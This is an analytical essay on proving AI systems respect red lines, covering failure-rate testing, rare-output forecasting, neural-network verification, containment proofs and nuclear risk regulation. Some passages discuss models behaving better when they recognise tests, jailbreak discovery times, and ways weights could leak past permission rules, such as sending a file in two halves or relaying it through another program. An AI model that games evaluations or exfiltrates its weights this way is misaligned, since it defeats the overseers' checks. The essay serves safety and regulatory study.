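Prior evidence helps much less when the limit is 10⁻²⁰ per use. If engineers were already 90% confident that an AI system's failure rate was 100 times lower than this limit, they would still need about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ clean tests to become 95% confident that it met the limit. This is only a quarter of the number they would need without that prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues also show that, with this form of prior belief, no amount of clean operation supports a claim stronger than the level the engineers believed they had reached. Almost all of the confidence in such a low failure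 rate has to come from the design evidence rather than tests.

Engineers also have reason to be modest about their initial confidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses claiming extremely improbable accidents "are so often wrong", and stressed that they can be wrong without any dishonesty. If developers do not understand how their AI model works, 90% confidence in a rate below 10⁻²² would be very hard to defend.

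### Learning from real use

Another reply to Butler and Finelli is that a regulator need not be confident about a system's whole lifetime when it enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new airliner. Flight tests before certification may amount to only about 1,000 flights, while a successful type such as the Airbus A320 family makes tens of millions. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

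Driverless cars show how much this can achieve. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that demonstrating the cars' safety would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the 275 million in Zhao and colleagues' example.

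In that distance, Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have been in the same areas. That works out to about three such crashes instead of an expected 58, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Waymo counts serious injuries and deaths together, so the comparison does not establish a separate fatality rate. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

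This is strong evidence for a claim that Kalra and Paddock thought nobody could establish by test-driving before release. But Waymo obtained it by deploying cars on public roads. Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a software version is safe enough, and it distinguishes that decision from this record. The mileage then shows whether the process behind those decisions was sound.

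A regulator could use the same staged approach for a red line against posing as a human, starting with a few thousand users and expanding if violations stay rare. The approach is harder to defend for unauthorised copying, because the first failure could be irreversible. Past use without violations also gives less reassurance than people may expect. If a system completed a trillion uses in a year without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be three per trillion, which is consistent with about three violations in the following year.

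### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur, a problem that Wu and Hilton (2024) call low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Ordinary sampling cannot do this, because a developer who runs a million tests will almost certainly see no failures whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton studied a deliberately simple case, the probability that a language model produces a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

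Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the fact that a prompt can be dangerous even if the model refuses it on one attempt. The same prompt might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability is very low for most prompts in a test set, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

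The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolates to the higher ones that a larger set would probably contain. Suppose, in an invented example, that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in nine million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so the logarithm halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 would elicit a harmful answer about once in 55 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in seven. A developer could therefore test 1,000 prompts, see no harmful answers, and still predict that some prompts in a larger set would elicit them fairly often.

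Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

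They also tried it on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. The last is close to the copying rule. The forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of five percentage points, or 14 points when no test prompt had made the harmful choice more likely than not. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with access to a real server.

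*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends the work on single tokens to probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has occurred. Researchers can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred samples. The paper also proposes scoring such estimates in a way that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms.

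To use this method, researchers need a score for how close the model is to the forbidden event. This is simple when the event is a single token, because the model computes a number for every token it might produce next. But making an unauthorised copy could take an agent hundreds of actions, and there is no obvious score for how close it is to doing so.

These methods should make safety testing considerably more informative, but they produce estimates, not proven upper limits. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from a million prompts to a trillion uses would be a millionfold increase, and a new type of failure could appear anywhere in that range. The researchers also assumed that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

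### Attackers and changed conditions

That assumption fails when attackers choose the prompts. The probability that matters is then their chance of success, which depends partly on how much time they have. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, increased roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still find some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

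Even without attackers, test prompts may differ from real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is to be expected, since most people do not ask for help with crimes. The test prompts may still resemble those that attackers use, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. Without some reason to think that tests resemble real use, finding no failures in testing sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

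The system itself may also change, for example when a company replaces a car's software after 69 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality to support the original claim. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that old evidence is similarly limited when a car moves to a new area. In its example, the car completes 200 driving scenarios in the new area without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises the assessor's confidence only from 84% to 90%, and more old scenarios would add very little.

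Test results can become outdated within months, because AI developers often replace a model in that time and the new one may have abilities the old one lacked. GPT-5.4, for example, succeeded in Air and colleagues' copying tests four months after the release of a model that had never succeeded. A regulator that accepts a test record should therefore specify which changes to the model, its tools or its users require new tests.

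### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, its test results understate its failure rate in real use. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, and breaks it 0.1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only one in 100 can reveal a violation. The developer would need about 300,000 tests, instead of 3,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

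Kaur makes the same point in terms of information. If a model decides whether it is being tested and then follows one strategy throughout, thousands of clean answers may all reflect that one decision and be closer to a single observation than to thousands of independent ones. A model's ability to recognise tests would also weaken the otherwise strong evidence from adaptive campaigns. A team that can break 90% of openly unsafe models will have less success against one that hides its behaviour from testers.

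The problem may grow as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how pre-deployment audits, monitoring during use and incident investigations could become less reliable. Testers can sometimes learn from a model's written reasoning that it suspected a test. Without written reasoning, they may be unable to tell whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

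A model does not necessarily behave differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test, and developers can make tests more realistic or replay tasks from real use. They can also monitor the model after deployment, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities as an early warning. But a model that would misbehave only when given an unusual opportunity may also behave well in ordinary use.

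For the copying rule, a developer can avoid part of the problem by testing the safeguards separately from the model. A network filter cannot recognise a test, so human attackers and other software can try thousands of times to get a file past it. If 3,000 varied and independent attempts all fail, the developer has good evidence that similar attempts would succeed less than once in 1,000 times. The evidence would not cover attack methods that no tester had thought of.

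## What formal proof can establish about an AI system

A proof can cover attacks that no tester has thought of. Researchers can now prove modest properties of small neural networks and much stronger properties of ordinary software. Nobody has proved that a large language model will respect a red line. The models are too large for existing methods, and for several red lines nobody knows what mathematical statement to prove.

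### Checking a whole range of inputs

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and usually applies a function before passing the number on. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A program verifies a network by working out which outputs are possible for a whole range of inputs, instead of trying the inputs one at a time.

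Suppose a tiny network takes readings x₁ and x₂ from two sensors, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The specification requires that y never exceeds 1.5. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ must each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This proves a bound for infinitely many pairs of readings, but the bound is too loose to establish the specification.

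The network does meet the specification. One hidden unit is positive only when x₁ is larger and the other only when x₂ is larger, so they can't both be positive. The calculation missed this because it treated the two units separately, and it produced an overapproximation, a set that contains every possible output and some impossible ones. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" when the overapproximation is severe, although they often work well in practice.

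The verifier can fix the mistake by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. Both cases meet the specification, which completes the proof.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each additional unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of the splits by tracking how the units depend on the inputs, but they still run out of time on hard problems. They then return "unknown", which leaves open whether the network is safe.

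### How far verifiers reach

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

Most of the networks were small. One set of problems used 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 units and five inputs. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The problems built around transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, used two networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

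Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a one-terabyte weights file at two bytes per parameter would hold 500 billion parameters. That is about 3,600 times as many as the largest network in the contest and more than six million times as many as either of those two transformers.

The properties are also much simpler than a red line. A typical one is that slightly changing the brightness of each pixel in a particular photograph will not change the classifier's label. Even this can be hard to guarantee. One network trained to be easy to verify labelled 84% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the correct label under very small changes for 66%. For changes four times as large, a network of the same design labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could guarantee 35%.

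A red line on an agent concerns long sequences of text and actions, and the agent's actions affect what it reads next. There is also no single input, such as a particular photograph, for a proof to start from. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof would have to cover all of them.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to verifying a complete language model of this kind. It certifies that, for 20 of 50 prompts, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would produce the same next token if someone slightly altered the numbers that represent the prompt's words. But these alterations were at most 7% as large as the change from swapping one token for its nearest neighbour, so the certificates do not cover any edit a user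 could make, even changing a single word. They are also weaker than a strict proof because the calculation relies partly on a sampled estimate with a safety margin.

This is real progress on a very hard problem, but it is still far from guaranteeing what an agent will do. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods for verifying language models as mainly probing and testing.

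Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Rounding is part of the problem, because many verifiers treat numbers as exact while computers store approximations. A regulator would therefore want the verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check. The contest's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually but do not yet.

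### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Without information about how a network works, a verifier has to check a vast number of possibilities. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the algorithm a network has learned, could allow the verifier to skip most of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 single-layer transformers they had trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

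A task this small can be checked by trying all 16.8 million inputs. That takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and establishes the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks find the answer. A network gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. Using part of this explanation, they proved that the networks were at least 95% accurate on average, with a proof of only about 34 million operations. A still shorter proof, of about two million operations, guaranteed only 70% accuracy.

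The guarantee weakens because no explanation is complete. The proof must allow for the most damage that anything the researchers cannot explain could do, and these allowances build up over the layers of a network. Suppose, with invented figures, that each layer adds an unexplained error of 0.01 and can also double any error it receives. After ten layers the proof must allow for an error of about 10, and after 40 layers for about 11 billion. The actual errors might mostly cancel out, but the researchers cannot assume this in the proof.

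Another obstacle was that researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for some individual layers, but the errors for the whole model were so large that the bound was worthless.

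The explanations may also be less stable than they look. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the simplified networks that researchers use as stand-ins when they interpret a language model. In their example, the features for a request suggest growing a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block it. After slight rewording with synonyms, the features suggest workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through. For one stand-in for GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would survive such rewording, even after retraining the stand-in to be more faithful. They think GPT-2 itself is partly responsible, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next token 21% of the time.

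*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changes a model until a proof becomes possible. Somani took a model of about GPT-2's size and a very simple task, deciding whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. He removed a hard-to-verify type of calculation and replaced some learned components with short programs. The resulting mechanism provably gives the correct answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify", and emphasises that the proof does not apply to the original model.

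*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, finds a "clear gap" between explaining a model's mechanisms and guaranteeing its safety. These results support that finding and also suggest that a developer who wants a proof will have to plan for it when designing the system, as Russell recommends, because adding one to a finished model is so difficult.

### Which red lines can be specified

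Better verifiers would help only where somebody can write down what to verify. This is often possible for rules against an AI system copying itself or breaking into computers, because engineers already have exact descriptions of files, connections and permissions. They have no comparable descriptions of a text's meaning or truth, which determine whether it gives weapons advice or defames someone.

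| Red line | A property that someone could prove | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copying | The agent's software never connects to a machine outside an approved list | A new system that the agent trains on an approved machine |
| Breaking into computers | The agent can log in only with credentials issued to it | An attack that bypasses the login page |
| Posing as a human | A filter recognises every question within a defined mathematical region | A question outside the region |
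| Weapons advice | No answer contains a term from a fixed list | The same advice in other words, or spread over several answers |
| Defamation | No answer names a person on a fixed list | A false statement that identifies someone without a name |

The properties for copying and intrusion would block many ways to cross those lines, and engineers can add more properties as they find gaps. A list of forbidden terms is a much poorer substitute for a rule on weapons advice, because it would miss a great deal of dangerous help and also block legitimate questions from doctors and historians.

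Some of the most important red lines are hard to specify. Helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, is among the gravest things an AI system could do and one of the hardest to define. If a law required formal proof for every red line, a developer would have to prove something about weapons advice, and would probably choose whatever property was provable.

One set of problems in the competition shows how a correct proof can leave a red line unguarded. The problems concern chatbots that must admit they are not human when a user asks. The researchers took examples of this question and produced variations with the same meaning. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew a box around the numbers for each group of variations. A verifier then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question.

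That proof covers infinitely many points, but nobody has proved that every way of asking the question falls inside a box. If a user asks in slang or in another language, the resulting list of numbers might fall outside every box. The network might then fail to recognize the question, and the chatbot might claim to be human, even though the proof is correct. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the network the verifier checked.

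*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes the same problem in a program that chooses between actions by checking them against ranked ethical rules. The program can prove which action best satisfies the rules, given a description of each action. If a description wrongly labels a manipulative message as honest, the program may choose that message, and its reasoning will still be formally correct.

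### Critics and a defence

Two critics raised these difficulties in 2024, soon after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared. Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a related argument in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

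Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply only to a mathematical model of the world, which will always be simplified and uncertain. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that bugs in its onboard software would not make the software fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a developer who relies on a world model has only moved the original problem "around a bit", since somebody must now show that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

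Ammann agrees that no model is perfect but replies that none has to be. A model can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If the model allows for everything that can really happen, plus some things that cannot, then any system that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and it errs only towards caution. The range calculation for the two-sensor network works the same way.

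Ammann is right about the logic, and the reply also refutes Dickson's narrower objection that guarantees would require detailed data about the initial state of the world. A world model can allow for a range of starting conditions, just as the two-sensor proof required only that the readings lie between 0 and 1.

The main objection still applies in a weaker form. Someone has to establish that the model allows for everything that can happen, and no proof inside the model can show this. Engineers can list the ways data may leave a server and inspect the hardware, but they know much less about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences, and Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

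Ammann replies that showing a virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a whole human body. It would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test errs on the side of caution, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It is a clever simplification, but the critics have the stronger argument, at least for now. A virus that destroyed crops could do enormous harm without entering a human cell, and the test is cautious only if biologists have correctly identified every route by which a virus can enter one.

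Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of an AI model are "completely intractable to reason about", even for a small model with a few billion parameters. Two years later, the competition results and the work on GPT-2 support this claim. He also argues that proofs which ignore rounding are irrelevant to real systems. That is too strong, because some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

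Ammann's proposal mostly avoids the need to prove anything about a model's weights, because it aims to contain a powerful model and check what it produces. This works when a verifier can assess the output, such as a plan for running an electricity grid. Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, accepting that natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. This concession matters for red lines because weapons advice and defamation usually reach people through conversation.

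Dickson also accuses supporters of guaranteed safety of promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann rightly answers that a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is also a guarantee. Dickson's mistake is understandable, given how confidently Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about proof.

His last major objection is that, even if a developer publishes a valid proof, a customer or an inspector may be unable to tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. Some of the cryptography exists. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that can prove in under 25 seconds that GPT-2 carried out a calculation correctly, without rerunning it. zkGPT does not yet handle long answers, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.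 Such a proof also cannot show that the developer has no other model running elsewhere, so Dickson still seems right that inspectors would need physical access for a red line on copying.

### The argument from undecidability

A more radical objection is that proving an advanced AI safe is mathematically impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues made this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, using a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial.

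No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will make an unauthorised copy of itself. Suppose a perfect checker existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then copies itself to another machine without authorisation. The new program would break the rule if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

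Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. Engineers need to check only one program at a time, and they can write it so that it is easy to analyse. Similarly, no general procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

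CSER's reply is convincing, and it fits how a licensing rule would work. A regulator can reject every system submitted without a proof, including some that are safe, so it does not need a checker that always reaches the right answer. The theorem does not rule out this approach.

CSER's reply also suggested that engineers could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. This is less practical now, because many AI agents routinely write and run their own code, and the restriction would remove much of their value. But the programs can run inside a sandbox, which controls what they can access. If engineers prove that nothing inside the sandbox can open a network connection, they do not have to predict what the programs inside will do. The sandbox is one particular program, designed to make such proofs possible.

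### What cheaper proofs change

When Ammann replied to the critics, AI systems had recently improved from 26% to 63% on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems whose proofs a computer can check. They have since produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, and that help has come faster than most people expected. But Dickson thought that help with the harder work of modelling and specification might come only with superintelligence, when it would be too late.

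This matters because labour has been the main cost of verified software. Ammann cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a complete formal proof, and a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA that showed formal methods could remove exploitable bugs. Both required a great deal of expert work. If AI can do most of the proving, developers could verify far more code, and a short checking program would catch any invalid step.

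A result from the competition for neural-network verifiers is an early sign of what AI can contribute. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University entered Vibecheck, a verifier they created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It came second, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. But nobody has proved that Vibecheck is correct, and its competition record has the usual limits of a test result. A regulator could rely on Vibecheck much more comfortably if it also produced proofs for an independent checker.

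Even if proofs become easy to produce, someone still has to write the statements to prove. Careless wording in those statements also becomes more dangerous when an AI system can search for any program that satisfies them. For example, the easiest way to satisfy the rule "never send the weights file to another machine" is with a program that does nothing. That failure is obvious, but reviewers might miss a program that obeys the rule as written and sends the file in two halves.

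AI can help people find such mistakes. Ammann proposes assistants that draft parts of a specification and look for surprising cases it permits, while people make the final decisions. An assistant could point out the two halves, for instance, but it could not decide how much chemistry a chatbot may teach, because that depends on how people weigh the benefits against the danger.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace general-purpose AI. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so companies would keep using it. He also points out that someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Both points are objections to doing without large models, and they matter less if developers keep the model and verify the software around it.

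### Proving the software around the model

A permission system is a good candidate for formal proof because it is small and its job is precisely defined. Suppose that there are two permissions a program on a server can hold, one to read the model's weights and one to send data outside. The specification is that no program ever holds both. Programs can ask the system to start another program, pass on a permission or give one up.

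Engineers can prove the rule in two steps. They first show that no program holds both permissions when the server starts, and then that no single request can take the server from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. The rule therefore holds after any number of requests in any order. Like any proof of containment, this one applies whatever the agent tries. If there were 100 kinds of request, testing every sequence of five would take ten billion tests, whereas the proof requires engineers to check each kind only once.

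However, this specification has a gap. One program could read the weights and pass them to another, which could then send them out. Neither program would hold both permissions, so the proof would be valid and the weights would still leak. The engineers need a stronger rule, under which any program that receives data from a program that reads the weights loses its permission to send. They can prove that the system enforces this rule in the same way, provided that the system controls every route by which programs exchange data.

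Ammann suggests that developers could further restrict a model that solves technical problems by requiring a proof that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The model could then influence the world only by giving or withholding that answer, which leaves no room for a hidden message. Most useful work has many acceptable answers, so this restriction would suit only a narrow set of tasks.

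An agent that writes software or answers email has to send data out, and no permission system can detect whether an innocent-looking message hides part of the model's weights. But the developer can limit how much data the agent sends. A counter that stops all outgoing traffic after ten megabytes a day is easy to specify and verify, and it works whatever the messages contain. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte weights file would take about 274 years.

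Such a limit would be strong evidence of compliance with the part of the copying rule that concerns the model's own weights. It would do much less to stop the agent from breaking into other computers, since an attack may need only a few kilobytes. For that red line, the developer would also have to restrict which machines the agent can contact and test whether it can misuse those it can still reach.

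## How nuclear and aviation regulators use probabilities

Russell and the supporters of safety cases both cite nuclear power and aviation as precedents. Both have a point, because in these industries the company carries the burden of proof and the regulator accepts a small risk of disaster. Probabilities help regulators decide how small that risk should be, but fixed engineering rules apply whatever the calculations show. Regulators rely much less on calculated failure rates for software, the part of a reactor or an aircraft most like an AI system.

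### An event tree in numbers

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by its staff, distinguishes three levels of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A Level 1 assessment of a reactor stops at damage to the core. Level 2 adds the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds the effects on people outside the plant.

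Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core, but it fails one time in 20. Its controls run on batteries, and one time in ten the staff do not restore power before the batteries run out.

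| Do both generators fail? | Does the steam pump fail? | Is power restored too late? | Result | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 0.04998 |
| Yes | No | No | Core safe | 0.0000171 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Core damage | 0.0000019 |
| Yes | Yes | Too late to matter | Core damage | 0.0000010 |

Each row is one path through the event tree, and its frequency is the product of the numbers along the path. The frequencies of the two paths that damage the core add up to 0.0000029 a year, or once in about 345,000 years. The numbers for the branches come from fault trees. A generator's fault tree might combine failing to start, failing while running and being out of service for maintenance, each with a rate from the plant's records.

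The calculation treats the two generators as independent, so the chance that both fail is one in 2,500. If one in 20 generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, that chance rises to about one in 735. Core damage then becomes more than three times as likely, at about one in 100,000 a year.

An omitted cause can matter much more, and a reader could not tell from the table that it was missing. For example, a high flood could disable the grid connection, the generators and the batteries at once. If such a flood came once in 10,000 years and always damaged the core, it would add 0.0001 a year, about 34 times the original total.

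### From design rules to risk figures

For years, American regulators licensed reactors by requiring each plant to withstand a set of hypothetical accidents under pessimistic assumptions. They also required defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure would not lead to disaster. Engineers call this approach deterministic because the rules contain no probabilities. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) explains that nobody had calculated how much risk remained.

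The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first comprehensive attempt to quantify the risk of reactor accidents. It estimated roughly one serious core accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. It also found that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break that plants were designed to survive, and it drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backups.

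In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC responded in January 1979 that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a danger, and its list of dangerous scenarios proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

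After the accident, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pressed it to say how safe a plant should be. The committee's 1980 trial proposal gave more weight to a rare accident that kills many people than to many accidents that kill one or two each. The NRC began trying out a set of goals in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. Under the final version, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

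Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Later guidance for new types of reactor puts these limits at about one in 2 million and one in 500,000 a year.

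Russell also starts from a risk people already live with when he compares AI with asteroids. But he would let AI roughly match that risk, whereas the NRC allows a plant to add only a thousandth to the existing risk.

Deaths outside a plant are hard to calculate, so the NRC also uses simpler measures. For each year a reactor operates, the benchmarks are a one in 10,000 chance of core damage and a one in 100,000 chance of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety.

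The 1986 policy had also proposed a limit of one in a million on the chance of a "large release", without defining the term. NRC staff tried for several years to define it, but found that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. They gave up in 1993, with the Commission's approval. Most of the harms on AI red-line lists are much harder to measure than radioactivity, so this is a discouraging precedent for settling their definitions quickly.

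The NRC (1995) then adopted a policy of using PRA more widely, wherever the methods and data were good enough, in a way that "complements" its deterministic approach. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies this policy to changes at existing plants. Siu and colleagues report that the guide treats an increase in core damage frequency of up to one in a million a year as small. If a plant's frequency is already above one in 10,000 a year, the NRC expects any proposed change to reduce the risk or leave it the same. The NRC refers applicants to a separate guide and an industry standard for checking whether the calculation is good enough.

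### Why "adequate protection" allows some risk

The legal test for a reactor licence is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires, rather than any of these figures. Congress left the regulator to decide what that means, and the NRC treats it as equivalent to "no undue risk". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the standard as reasonable assurance of adequate protection, which does not require a company to eliminate all risk. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in 1987.

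The NRC normally presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately protected. If new information reveals an unexpected hazard, the NRC can require more protection, and it does not consider cost when deciding how much is adequate. Beyond that level, it can order improvements to an existing plant only if they would increase safety substantially and justify their cost.

The safety goals are instead meant to help the NRC judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. In 1990 the Commission decided that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". A plant with a calculated core damage frequency of one in 5,000 would therefore attract close attention but not automatically be breaking the law.

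A regulator could adopt the same structure for AI by making compliance with a red line a condition of deployment while still accepting residual risk. But it would have to define "adequate" more precisely than Congress did, because it would lack decades of detailed engineering rules to rely on.

### Checking Russell's figure

Russell told Whitworth that the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times higher.

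| Event | Figure per reactor-year | How many times looser than Russell's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, NRC benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Core damage, industry goal for new designs | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Large early release, NRC guideline | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Large release, 1986 proposal | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
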